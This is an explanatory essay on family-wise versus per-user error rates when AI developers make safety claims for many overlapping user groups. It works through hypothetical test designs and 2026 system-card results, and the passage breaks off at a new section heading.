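# Family-wise and per-user error rates for AI safety claims tested across overlapping user groups

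## Why testing many user groups produces false safety claims

AI developers often test a model separately for different user groups, such as teenagers, speakers of a particular language, or people with health questions. Each test can lead the developer to claim that the model is safe enough for that group, but the claim may be false because the model happened to do well on the limited number of prompts tried. The risk is small for a single claim, but a developer that makes twenty is much more likely to make at least one false claim, even if every test is sound. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, or multiplicity, and have studied it mostly in drug trials and psychology experiments.

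Two error rates can measure this risk. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false claim of safety across all the claims tested. The *per-user error rate*, which biostatisticians call the population-wise error rate (PWER), is the probability that a randomly chosen user belongs to at least one group for which the developer has falsely claimed safety. The same set of tests can have a tolerable PWER even when its FWER is too high.

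### One claim, one test

A *slice* is a group of users or uses for which a developer reports a separate safety result, such as under-18s or medical questions. A *safety claim* states that the model's rate of unsafe responses in a slice is below a given limit. For example, a developer might claim that the rate for under-18s is below 1%. The developer cannot observe every conversation under-18s will have with the model, so it draws 300 prompts at random from the kind they send, runs the model on them, and has reviewers mark each response as safe or unsafe.

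A hypothesis test turns those 300 marks into a decision. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, an assumption that is kept unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the true unsafe rate is 1% or higher. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) certifies language models in the same way, assuming that a model is unsafe until the evidence justifies rejecting that assumption. The developer fixes a rule in advance, for example to *certify* the slice, or conclude that it is safe enough, only if none of the 300 responses is unsafe. To *flag* a slice is to conclude that it is not safe enough. The cut-off in the rule, here zero unsafe responses, is the *critical value*.

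If a slice's true rate of unsafe responses is exactly 1%, each response is safe with probability 0.99, and the chance of 300 safe responses in a row is 0.99 to the power 300, or 4.9%. A model with this rate fails the standard but passes the test about one time in twenty. With a true rate of 2% the chance drops to 0.2%, so among slices that fail the standard, one exactly at the limit is the most likely to pass. Certifying a slice whose true rate is at or above the limit is a *type I error*, called a *false assurance* here. The *significance level* is the maximum probability of this error that the developer allows, conventionally 5%. Many reports give a *p-value* instead of just a verdict. The p-value is the probability that a slice exactly at the limit would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. Zero unsafe responses in 300 has a p-value of 0.049, which is low enough to certify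 at the 5% level. A single unsafe response raises it to 0.20, which is too high to certify.

The opposite mistake, a *type II error*, is failing to certify a slice that is safe. Feng and colleagues note that this may lead developers to withhold safe and useful models needlessly. *Power* is the probability of avoiding this mistake, and it depends on how far the true unsafe rate is below the limit. If the model's true unsafe rate among under-18s is 0.1%, the 300-prompt test certifies that slice 74% of the time, but this drops to 22% if the true rate is 0.5%, which is half the limit. More prompts, with a suitably adjusted cut-off, would raise both figures.

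Real audits can have much less power than that. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares the error rates of a content-moderation system across language groups. The system wrongly marked two of 12 safe items as harmful in the group with no identifiable language, and four of 46 in the English group. A simulation put the power to detect this gap of about eight percentage points at roughly 11%. The null hypothesis in that audit was that the groups do not differ, so low power favours the system, because the test will usually miss a real gap. In a safety claim the null hypothesis is that the slice is unsafe, so low power works against the developer, because the test will often fail to certify a safe slice. Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) makes this point and gives too small a sample as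 one possible reason for failing to reject. A developer's failure to certify a slice is therefore not enough reason to flag it.

### How the errors add up

A 5% error rate applies to a single test. If a second test uses fresh prompts, the chance that both avoid a type I error (a false positive) is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and each further test multiplies that chance by another 0.95. FDA guidance applies the same arithmetic to drug trials, where the chance of wrongly finding a benefit is usually set at 2.5% per test. Two independent tests raise the chance of at least one false success to about 5%, three to about 7%, and ten to about 22%. The guidance is mainly about trials that measure several outcomes, but it also lists demographic subgroups as a source of this inflation. The chance rises faster when each test has a 5% error rate. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (Bender and Lange, 2001)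 puts the chance of at least one false positive in 100 such independent tests at 99.4%.

These figures assume that every null hypothesis is true and that the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another. When tests share data, their errors tend to occur together and the chance of at least one is usually lower, though Bender and Lange note that no simple formula then exists. The average number of errors is easier to calculate. It is the number of true null hypotheses times the error rate of each test, whether or not the tests are independent. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) recounts the statistician's example of a scientist who has 18 apparent findings from 250 tests at the 5% level. Those tests would produce 12.5 on average even if there were nothing to find, so 18 gives little reason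 for enthusiasm.

Investigators can easily keep adding groups to test. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Shaffer, 1995) recounts how the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot recognized this problem in 1843. Someone studying the chance of a male birth could divide births by legitimacy, by birth order, or by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion, and so on without limit. The public then hears only about the division that produced a striking result and can't judge whether it arose by chance. Modern studies tend to declare their groups beforehand, but they can still test many. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines a clinical AI application across 158 prespecified patient subgroups, many of them combinations of two or three characteristics. If a developer tested 158 groups at the 5% level and every group was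 exactly at the safety limit, it would issue about eight false assurances on average.

### An assistant with twenty slices

A smaller hypothetical case is easier to follow. Imagine an assistant whose developer describes each user by five attributes with four levels each.

| Attribute | Slices |
|---|---|
| Age | under 18; 18–34; 35–64; 65 and over |
| Language | English; Spanish; Hindi; any other |
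| Main use | medical questions; schoolwork; work tasks; anything else |
| Region | Americas; Europe; Africa; Asia and Pacific |
| Access | phone app; web browser; voice speaker; another company's app |

That makes 20 slices, and every user belongs to five of them, one from each row. A 15-year-old in Mexico who asks medical questions in Spanish on a phone belongs to the slices for under-18s, Spanish, medical questions, the Americas and the phone app. The developer tests each claim at the 5% level and writes a separate set of prompts for each slice, so the 20 tests are independent.

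Suppose the true unsafe rate is exactly at the limit in all 20 slices. This is unlikely for a real model, but the developer does not know the true rates, and a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. The chance that all 20 tests avoid a false assurance is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%, so the family-wise error rate is 64%. The developer's report contains one false assurance on average, but the chance of at least one is well below 100% because sometimes the report contains none and sometimes two or three.

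The teenager in Mexico faces a smaller risk, because 15 of the 20 claims concern groups to which this user does not belong. Wrongly certifying the assistant for Hindi speakers or for people over 65 would be a bad mistake, but it would not falsely reassure this user. The chance that at least one of the other five claims is a false assurance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. (The statistics teaching page *Experimentwise Error Rate* gives the same figure, 0.226, for any five independent tests at this level.) Every user belongs to five groups, so the per-user error rate is 23% whatever the mix of users.

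Both numbers come from the same set of tests. They differ because most false assurances are about slices that most users don't belong to. Dividing the per-user rate of 23% by the family-wise rate of 64% shows that when the developer's report contains a false assurance, on average about 35% of users belong to a slice that has one. The family-wise rate counts that report as a failure, while the per-user rate counts it as a failure only for those users.

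The gap between the family-wise and per-user rates depends on how much the slices overlap. If the 20 slices were 20 languages, with each user counted under only one, the family-wise rate would still be 64%, but the per-user rate would fall to 5% because each user would depend on a single claim. If every user belonged to all 20 slices, both rates would be 64%.

### Two overlapping slices

The teenager and a 40-year-old who asks medical questions share a slice without sharing all of them. To keep track of who depends on which claims, it helps to cut the users into pieces that do not overlap. A *stratum* consists of all users who belong to exactly the same set of slices. With only two slices, under-18s and medical questions, there are three strata:

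```
Slice 1: under-18s          |===============================|
Slice 2: medical questions                  |===============================|
Strata                      | under-18 only |     both      | medical only  |
Claims that apply           |    1 claim    |   2 claims    |    1 claim    |
```

The first stratum holds under-18s who mainly use the assistant for something other than medical questions, the second holds under-18s who mainly ask medical questions, and the third holds adults who mainly ask medical questions. Each user falls into only one stratum. The full example has up to 1,024 strata, one for each combination of five levels, even though the developer makes only 20 claims.

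If both slices are at their limits and the tests are independent, each at the 5% level, a user in either outer stratum has a 5% chance of belonging to a slice with a false assurance. For a user in the middle stratum, where the slices overlap, the chance is just under 10%, because either claim could be false. The family-wise rate equals the risk for users in the overlap, who depend on the most claims. The per-user rate averages the risk over all three strata, weighting each by its *prevalence*, the share of covered users who fall in it. If 20% of covered users are in the overlap, the per-user rate is about 6%.

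Brannath, Hillner and Rohmeyer (2022) reason this way in *The population-wise error rate for clinical trials with overlapping populations*, which introduced the per-user rate for trials of drugs aimed at patients with particular biomarkers. They argue that if the patient groups do not overlap, the study is effectively a set of separate trials that share infrastructure, and no correction is needed. Patients in an overlap face several chances of error, and the per-user average accounts for this. The family-wise rate also counts combinations of errors that could never reach the same person. In the 20-slice example, it combines the risk of a false assurance for under-18s with the risk of one for over-65s, though no user is in both groups.

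A similar idea appeared earlier in education statistics. Shaffer describes a US report that compared school results across 40 states and other jurisdictions, a total of 780 pairs. To keep the chance of any false difference small, the report used a significance level of 5% divided by 780 for each pair. But each state appears in only 39 of those pairs. An official who cares about only one state could reasonably have divided by 39 instead, and would then have found some differences that the report did not declare.

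The family-wise rate goes back to Tukey and the psychologist Thomas Ryan. Tukey introduced the term "family" in the early 1950s and set out the theory in a 1953 manuscript that went unpublished for four decades. Ryan wrote about "experimentwise" error from 1959. He favored strictness because following up a false lead can waste a great deal of time and money, according to Keselman (2015) in *Per Family or Familywise Type I Error Control*. Brannath and colleagues introduced the per-user rate in 2022.

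### Which probability to keep small

A developer can lower either rate by requiring stronger evidence before it certifies a slice, but unless it also collects more data, it will fail to certify more slices that are safe. So it matters which rate it controls. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *Multiple type I error concepts for clinical trials with overlapping populations*, describe the family-wise rate as a maximal risk and the population-wise rate as an average one. Limiting the family-wise rate to 5% therefore takes stronger evidence than limiting the population-wise rate to the same level.

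There is a decent case for each error rate. Bender and Lange think it logical to control the family-wise rate when a whole family of tests will be summed up in one conclusion, such as "we tested 20 groups and the assistant is safe for all of them." A single false assurance makes that conclusion false. But the parent of the teenager in Mexico wants to know whether the assistant is safe for this child, and the claim about Hindi speakers has no bearing on that.

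An average can also make a serious error look negligible. Suppose 19 of the 20 slices are comfortably safe and the one at its limit is a small group with 2% of users. The chance of a false assurance for that group is 5%, and so is the family-wise rate. The per-user rate is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%, because the other 98% of users are in slices that are safe. The main difficulty in choosing which of the two rates to keep small is deciding whether 0.1% describes the risk fairly or hides the risk to the small group.

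## What AI safety reports test, and for which users

Calculating either error rate for a real model requires knowing which groups its developer tested, on how many prompts, and how many users each group contains. The main public source for this information is the *system card* or model card, which developers publish with a new model to report their tests. Recent cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind split safety results mainly by topic and give much less information about the users.

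### Topics, products and people

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model responded to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response counted as harmless if it did not help with the harm. Anthropic tested the model on the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products, and on claude.ai, its own app. The API tests used no system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), while the system prompt on claude.ai includes safety instructions. Responses were harmless 94.67% of the time on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so the unsafe rate was about eleven times higher on the API.

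These two overall rates cover 224 combinations of area, language and setting (16 × 7 × 2), so they can look good even if the model does badly in one area. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview had an overall harmless rate of 97.84% but failed more than a quarter of the tests on illegal and controlled substances, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's card. The model's results hardly differed between languages. Anthropic also names illegal substances as the main reason Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 on the API, but its table of overall results has no row for that area.

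Anthropic publishes separate figures for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and elections. These figures are grouped by use, not by user group, and the category names can mislead. The child-safety tests cover requests about subjects such as sexual abuse, grooming and child marriage, not how the model treats children, and claude.ai is open only to adults. A failure on these tests could harm a child who has never used the model. The per-user error rate does not count that child because it averages over users.

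OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model scored against OpenAI's stricter rules for under-18s in six categories: sexual content, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, emotional reliance, self-harm, and gore. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on. In real use, the model applies those protections to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult would not get them, so that teenager's parents could learn very little from a good result on these tests.

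Other demographic groups appear in Anthropic's safety tests mostly as the subjects of questions. One item in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering describes two book-club organizers, aged 78 and 22, and asks which was forgetful without giving enough information to tell. The benchmark covers age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, and Anthropic reports accuracy for all of these categories combined. Fable 5.1 scored 100% on ambiguous questions and 89.9% on questions where the text contains the answer. This is evidence about stereotypes of older people, but it doesn't show whether older people get safe answers.

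Medical questions are also hard to fit into the framework, because OpenAI tests them with HealthBench, which marks answers against a list of criteria and combines quality and safety in one score. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the version for clinicians, after adjusting for answer length. The score is useful for comparing models, but it cannot be converted into a rate of unsafe responses. OpenAI also had to revise Astra's HealthBench scores in September 2026 because it had misconfigured the original tests, a kind of mistake that no statistical error rate covers.

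Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives readers even less information. It reports automated safety results as changes from the previous model, such as +0.10% for text safety, and combines multiple languages in a single test. Without the previous model's results, readers can't tell from these changes whether the new model is below any given limit.

### One set of results in detail

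Anthropic's separate figures for Fable 5.1 are detailed enough to examine as safety claims. The single-message tests measure how often Fable 5.1's response is harmless. In the conversation tests, a second model plays a user with a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's experts. A conversation counts as a success only if Fable 5.1 behaves appropriately throughout.

| Subject | Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
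|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | single messages | 99.90% (± 0.15) | 99.98% (± 0.05) |
| Child safety | conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | single messages | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Disordered eating | single messages | 95.69% (± 0.96) | 99.43% (± 0.36) |
| Elections | single messages | 99.67% (± 0.66) | 100% |

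The commentary beside such figures comes closest to a safety claim. Anthropic writes that the model "maintained core child safety protections" and that its results in child-safety conversations are within the margin of error of those for recent models. On suicide and self-harm, it describes overall performance as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. Most of these statements compare one model with another, so they are reassuring only to readers who already think the earlier model was safe enough.

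The comparisons between models are also less precise than they appear. In child-safety conversations on the API, the new model, Fable 5.1, scored 84% and Mythos 5 scored 89%. If the published margins are treated as 95% intervals and the two tests as independent, the five-point difference has a margin of about eight points, so Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from 13 points worse to three points better. On self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%, each with a margin of 14 points, so Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better.

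Anthropic does not state how many self-harm conversations it ran, but a margin of 14 points corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. "Comparable" here mostly means that the test was too small to find a difference, because with 50 conversations for each model, a standard test would miss a true fall from 60% to 40% about half the time.

Repeated comparisons of this kind can hide a slow decline. On child-safety conversations through the API, Mythos 5 scored 89%, followed by Opus 5 at 86% and Fable 5.1 at 84%. Each step is within the margin of error and the whole sequence may be chance, but a real decline in small steps would look the same. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model's election results as slightly lower than Opus 5's "but within the margin of error". Comparing every new model with the same fixed limit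 would catch such a decline.

The difference between the two settings is much clearer. In self-harm conversations, the model behaved appropriately 60% of the time on the API and 94% on claude.ai, a 34-point gap that is far outside the margins of error. For someone in distress, the app they use may matter more than which recent Claude model it runs on. The API figure shows how much the model's behavior depends on added safety instructions and safeguards. It doesn't describe any particular app, because other companies can write their own safety instructions and Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards it uses in production.

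These slices overlap. A person who uses another company's app and discusses both an eating disorder and suicidal thoughts depends on at least two rows of the API column. Under-18s aren't officially allowed to use claude.ai, so any who use the model should be doing so through another company's app. The API results, tested without a system prompt, are weaker than those for claude.ai. Anthropic requires companies that serve minors to add further safeguards, but its table has no results for under-18s with those safeguards.

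OpenAI's tests also overlap. The company tests self-harm separately in difficult conversations for users in general, under the rules for under-18s, and in long simulated conversations about mental health. A teenager who discusses self-harm with the assistant over many messages could depend on all three results.

### Limits, margins and the number of claims

The election row is based on 300 harmful prompts, the same number as in the test described earlier. The API score of 99.67% therefore corresponds to one harmful response, and the claude.ai score of 100% to none. If Anthropic had committed in advance to that test's 1% limit and 5% significance level, the claude.ai version would have passed and the API version would have failed. Even the perfect score is consistent with a true unsafe rate of almost 1%, though Anthropic reports it without a margin of error. The calculation also assumes that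 the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, which isn't quite true because Anthropic based them on patterns in real use.

Anthropic sets no pass limit of this kind when it reports its results on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating. OpenAI writes that it tests models without their outer safeguards to make sure their underlying behavior meets "our safety bar", but it doesn't give a number for that bar. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model is below the higher danger threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what test score would have led to a different conclusion. If a developer chooses the limit after seeing the scores, it can always find one that the model passes, so any significance level it reports means little.

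A single failure-rate limit for every slice would not work with the current tests. Anthropic grades its conversation tests against different criteria in each risk area and warns readers not to compare scores between areas. It also grades responses to single messages strictly. Many of the responses about illegal drugs it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A 5% failure rate could therefore be alarming in one area but mostly reflect strict grading in another.

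OpenAI builds many of its tests from real conversations that earlier models handled poorly, because its older tests had become too easy to tell models apart. It warns that the resulting error rates, including those for under-18s, do not represent ordinary use. Testing this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it can't support a claim that the unsafe rate among under-18s is below 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the public, states that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently for under-18s but omits the warning.

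The under-18 results are still evidence of progress. Astra outscored the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories. If the two models were equally good and the six tests were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 64. The tests probably are not fully independent, so the true probability is higher, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. It supports the claim that Astra is better than Sol, but doesn't show that Astra is safe enough.

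OpenAI is less careful with an unfavorable result. Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful content in tests that combine text and images, and OpenAI dismisses the drop as not statistically significant without naming the significance test it used. As in the content-moderation audit described earlier, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence against a real drop if the test had little power.

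Each margin of error covers only one result, so it does not account for the number of claims being made. If the nine margins in the table above were independent 95% intervals, there would be a 37% chance that at least one missed the true value. Anthropic does not correct for this in its sections on harmful requests, child safety and mental health. OpenAI provides 95% intervals for its tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but none in its HealthBench table.

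Developers use the logic of the family-wise rate elsewhere. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. The security company Gray Swan ran a similar test with malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. It estimated an 8.5% chance for Astra and a 27.0% chance for GPT-5.6 Sol that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Both tests account for the model having several chances to fail. The same reasoning applies when a developer has several chances to be wrong about the model, but developers don't apply it to safety results for different topics and users.

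The number of claims also grows with every release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24 and cards for three more releases by mid-November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026. Even if a developer kept the family-wise rate at 5% within each card, four independent cards would have up to a 19% chance of containing at least one false assurance. This matters only if the older models are still in use, since a false assurance about a retired model no longer affects anyone.

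Calculating the per-user rate also requires the share of users in each slice and in each overlap between slices. Anthropic does not report these shares with its results on child safety and mental health, nor does OpenAI with its results for under-18s. An outsider who knew the test rules could put an upper limit on the family-wise rate by adding up the error rates of the separate tests. They still could not calculate the actual per-user rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many people use the assistant in Hindi, or how many of them also ask about self-harm.

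Documentation rules call for developers to report results by group, but leave most of these choices open. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups of patients. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to document accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Providers must also test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The Act does not specify the thresholds or set a maximum for the chance of a false claim, whether about one group or across all of them.

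## Turning a safety statement into a testable claim

To test the claim that "the assistant is safe for under-18s", a developer needs both a limit, such as 1%, and a null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is the conclusion that stands unless there is enough evidence for the alternative, and choosing it determines which of two possible mistakes the significance level keeps rare.

### Certifying and flagging

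The under-18 test described earlier starts by assuming that the model is not safe enough, so its 5% significance level caps the chance of a false assurance. An auditor looking for problems would normally start by assuming that the unsafe rate is within the limit. The 5% then caps the chance of a *false alarm*, or flagging a slice that is within the limit. Both tests can use the same 300 responses.

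| | To certify a slice | To flag a slice |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The unsafe rate is 1% or higher | The unsafe rate is within the 1% limit |
| Error that the test limits | False assurance | False alarm |
| Rule for 300 prompts at the 5% level | No unsafe responses | Seven or more unsafe responses |
| Usual effect of too few prompts | Safe slices go uncertified | Unsafe slices go unflagged |

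The cut-off of seven follows from the binomial distribution. In a slice just inside the limit, 300 prompts produce about three unsafe responses on average. The chance of seven or more is 3.3%, while the chance of six or more is 8.3%, which is too high for a 5% test.

A count of one to six unsafe responses supports neither conclusion. A slice with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, falls in this range about 60% of the time. An auditor who wants to keep adding prompts until the result is clear needs a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

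A developer who runs the flagging test cannot conclude that every unflagged slice is safe. With only ten prompts, the test needs at least two unsafe responses to flag a slice, so a slice with a true unsafe-response rate of 5% goes unflagged 91% of the time.

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the null hypothesis that a model performs equally well for every group, and they certify the model as fair whenever the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. Their significance level limits the chance of refusing a certificate to a perfectly fair model, but not the chance of certifying an unfair one. A certificate is also easier to get when the auditor collects less data.

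Collecting more data would not completely fix this, since no finite sample can establish that a difference is exactly zero. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* makes this point about medical studies and recommends testing against a range of values, such as any increase in risk up to a factor of 1.25. A 1% limit on unsafe responses also defines a range. The fairness method already produces confidence intervals, so it could be repaired similarly if an auditor certified a group only when the whole interval lay inside a tolerable range.

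### Proof of safety and proof of hazard

Biostatisticians have argued for decades about the direction of the null hypothesis, calling the two options *proof of safety* (certifying) and *proof of hazard* (flagging). One of them, Irwin Bross, argued in 1985 that proof of safety is much harder. The numbers above support his view, since two unsafe responses out of ten are enough to flag a slice, while ten safe responses out of ten are far too few to certify it.

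Much of the later debate concerned genetically modified crops. Field trials traditionally tested for any difference between a modified crop and an ordinary one, and finding none counted in the modified crop's favor. A test that starts by assuming a difference shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to demonstrate safety then has to run well-replicated experiments with enough statistical power, as *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* explains. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* objects to the phrase "proof of hazard" because many differences between crops are harmless. That objection is weaker when the test concerns a limit on unsafe responses, since exceeding the limit is a problem by definition.

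In *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reverses the usual null hypothesis for field studies and assumes that a pesticide harms bees. By the time these studies are done, simpler assessments have failed to rule out a risk.

Reversing the null hypothesis does not settle how strict the test should be. EFSA uses a significance level of 20% rather than the conventional 5%. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) compares EFSA's test with an alternative that Hotopp and colleagues proposed. In simulations, EFSA's test kept the chance of a false "low risk" verdict below 20% for every harmful effect tried. At the same nominal level, the alternative produced considerably more false verdicts, and it needed a level of about 2% to give the same protection. A developer that reports "tested at the 5% level"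 should therefore also report which error the 5% refers to, and for what true unsafe rate.

### How correction can hide harm

Drug trials usually look for side effects in the flagging direction. Investigators start from the assumption that the drug makes no difference, then compare many symptoms and laboratory results between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA publishes, describes p-values here as a "flagging device" for differences that deserve a closer look. It accepts adjustments for multiplicity when investigators test safety data, but adds that the type II error, which here means missing a real harm, "is usually of more concern".

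Suppose an auditor tests the 20-slice assistant with 300 prompts per slice and wants at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm. A simple method is to divide the 5% by 20 and run each test at the 0.25% level, which raises the cut-off for a flag from seven unsafe responses to ten. For a slice with a true unsafe rate of 3%, three times the limit, the chance of a flag then falls from 80% to 41%. The correction protects the developer from false alarms, but it also makes the audit more likely to miss the risk to users in that slice.

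The same correction has the opposite effect on certificates. With 300 prompts, no slice can pass at the 0.25% level, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 4.9%. The developer has to collect more data or make no claim, and either choice makes a false assurance less likely. Delaying a safe product can still hurt users, but the developer can reduce that risk by running a bigger test.

ICH E9 also recommends confidence intervals over hypothesis tests when investigators want to show that a drug has no unacceptable effect. When harmful events are rare, the interval is often wide, which shows readers how little the trial has established. An AI developer could follow this advice by publishing each slice's verdict with an upper bound on that slice's unsafe rate.

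### Flags and the false discovery rate

Fairness auditors face the same two tasks. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) hold certificates of fairness to a stricter standard than flags because they consider a false certificate more consequential than a false flag. They want a high probability that every certificate issued is correct, which amounts to controlling the family-wise error rate. They find the necessary critical value by repeatedly resampling the audit data (the bootstrap). For flags, they allow some errors.

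For flags, they control the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of flags that are false. An audit that raises no flags has a proportion of zero. Holding this rate at 10% means that the proportion of false flags, averaged over many audits, is at most 10%, though it can be higher in any single audit.

Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, an algorithm that assigns criminal defendants a risk score for reoffending. They divided 6,781 defendants into 58 overlapping subgroups by race, sex and age. A false positive was someone COMPAS rated high-risk who did not reoffend within two years. They tested whether each subgroup's false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, holding the false discovery rate at 10%. The audit flagged younger African-American defendants and also nearly every subgroup of people under 25, which suggests that the problem affects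 young defendants more generally.

They chose the flags with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows:

1. Rank the 58 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank its own cut-off, equal to the rank times 10% divided by 58. The smallest p-value has a cut-off of 0.17%, the second smallest 0.34%, and the twentieth 3.4%.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and flag that subgroup and every subgroup ranked before it.

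A simple family-wise correction at 10% would apply the 0.17% cut-off to all 58 subgroups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure becomes more lenient as more subgroups show evidence of problems, since one false flag among 20 is a small proportion.

Overlap makes the groups' p-values dependent, but Cherian and Candès prove that this guarantee still holds in large samples, however the groups overlap, if each outcome is binary and the benchmark is known in advance. Marking responses safe or unsafe against a fixed 1% limit meets both conditions. Their p-values rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when a group has only two or three unsafe responses, so an auditor working near a 1% limit would need large samples or exact binomial p-values.

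The false discovery rate also counts groups rather than people, so a false flag on a subgroup of 30 defendants counts as much as one on a subgroup of 3,000. If an audit flags under-25s, women under 25 and white women under 25, it has flagged white women under 25 three times. This is tolerable if a flag only prompts a closer look, but less so if the developer withdraws the product from each flagged group.

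The same standard would be too lenient for certificates. If a developer regularly certified 20 slices with a false discovery rate of 10%, about two of the 20 certificates could be false on average. A parent who is falsely assured about under-18s has no reason to look further, whereas an investigator can check a false flag.

Any flagging audit can still miss real problems. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure for clinical risk models on synthetic patients, so they knew where the real disparities were. They point out that a clean result can mean that no disparity exists, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to find anything. Across the 15 patient characteristics they examined, such as income and insurance status, the size of a disparity correlated only moderately with how often the audit detected it (a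 rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each disparity by the smallest one the data could reliably reveal.

### Formal findings and early warnings

Flags can serve two purposes. A regulator that intends to fine a developer needs strong evidence, while a safety team looking for early signs of trouble may prefer extra false alarms to missed problems. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) build a strict test for the first purpose and more sensitive screening tests for the second. They call the strict test "violation certification", but in the terms used here it is a flag, because it certifies that something is wrong.

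They simulated audits of 26 groups that did not overlap, with 1,000 observations in total, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target. When half the groups had a disparity of twice the tolerance, the strict test found 19% of them and the most sensitive screening test found 58%. On average, 4% of the strict test's flags were false, compared with 16% for the screening test. When every group's disparity was exactly at the tolerance, and therefore acceptable, the screening test raised at least one false flag in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the strict test. Screening flags are therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but a regulator should not treat them as findings.

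The same researchers also returned to COMPAS to test how often defendants rated high-risk reoffended. The proportion was higher among African-American than among white defendants, and the gap was at least 2.5 percentage points under the strict test at the 90% confidence level. That is a violation if the tolerance is one point, but with a tolerance of three points, Tang and colleagues find no violation and their screening tests raise no alert. The data are the same, so whoever sets the tolerance largely determines the verdict. Finding no violation at three points does not show that the gap is below three points, because 2.5 is only a lower bound; showing that would require a test in the certifying direction.

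### An average, a joint claim or a list

After choosing the direction of the test, the developer has to decide how much to claim at once. For the assistant with 20 slices, the least demanding option is to claim that the unsafe rate averaged over all users is below 1%. This takes a single test on prompts sampled from all users, so it needs no multiplicity correction. But the claim doesn't limit the unsafe rate for any particular group. If 2% of users face an unsafe rate of 20% and everyone else faces 0.1%, the average is about 0.5%, well below the limit. The average unsafe rate also differs from the per-user error rate, which averages the chance of a false assurance.

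A *joint claim* is much stronger. It states that the unsafe rate is below 1% in all 20 slices. The null hypothesis is that the rate is 1% or higher in at least one slice. The developer tests each slice at the 5% level and makes the joint claim only if all 20 pass.

This needs no correction for the number of slices. Suppose the joint claim is false because the model is not safe enough for Hindi speakers. The developer can make the claim only if the Hindi slice passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the other 19 slices to pass can only lower that chance. This holds for any number of slices, whether or not the tests are independent. If several slices are unsafe, the developer is even less likely to make the false claim, because all of them would have to pass by luck.

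Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The null hypothesis is a union of possibilities (the model fails in the first slice, or in the second, and so on), and the developer rejects it only if every slice passes (the intersection). *Survival analysis under non-proportional hazards* (2020) attributes the principle to a 1982 paper by Berger and uses it to justify testing both sides of an equivalence claim without correction. In practice, the developer only needs to check the worst result, which with 20 slices is the largest of the 20 p-values. *Equivalence tests for binary efficacy-toxicity responses* (2019) tests a joint claim about a drug's benefits and its toxicity in the same way, by checking whether the larger of the two p-values is at or below the significance level.

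A developer that publishes nothing unless every slice passes has at most a 5% chance of publishing any false assurance. The joint claim therefore already controls the family-wise rate, as Bender and Lange advise when one conclusion sums up many tests.

### What the joint claim costs

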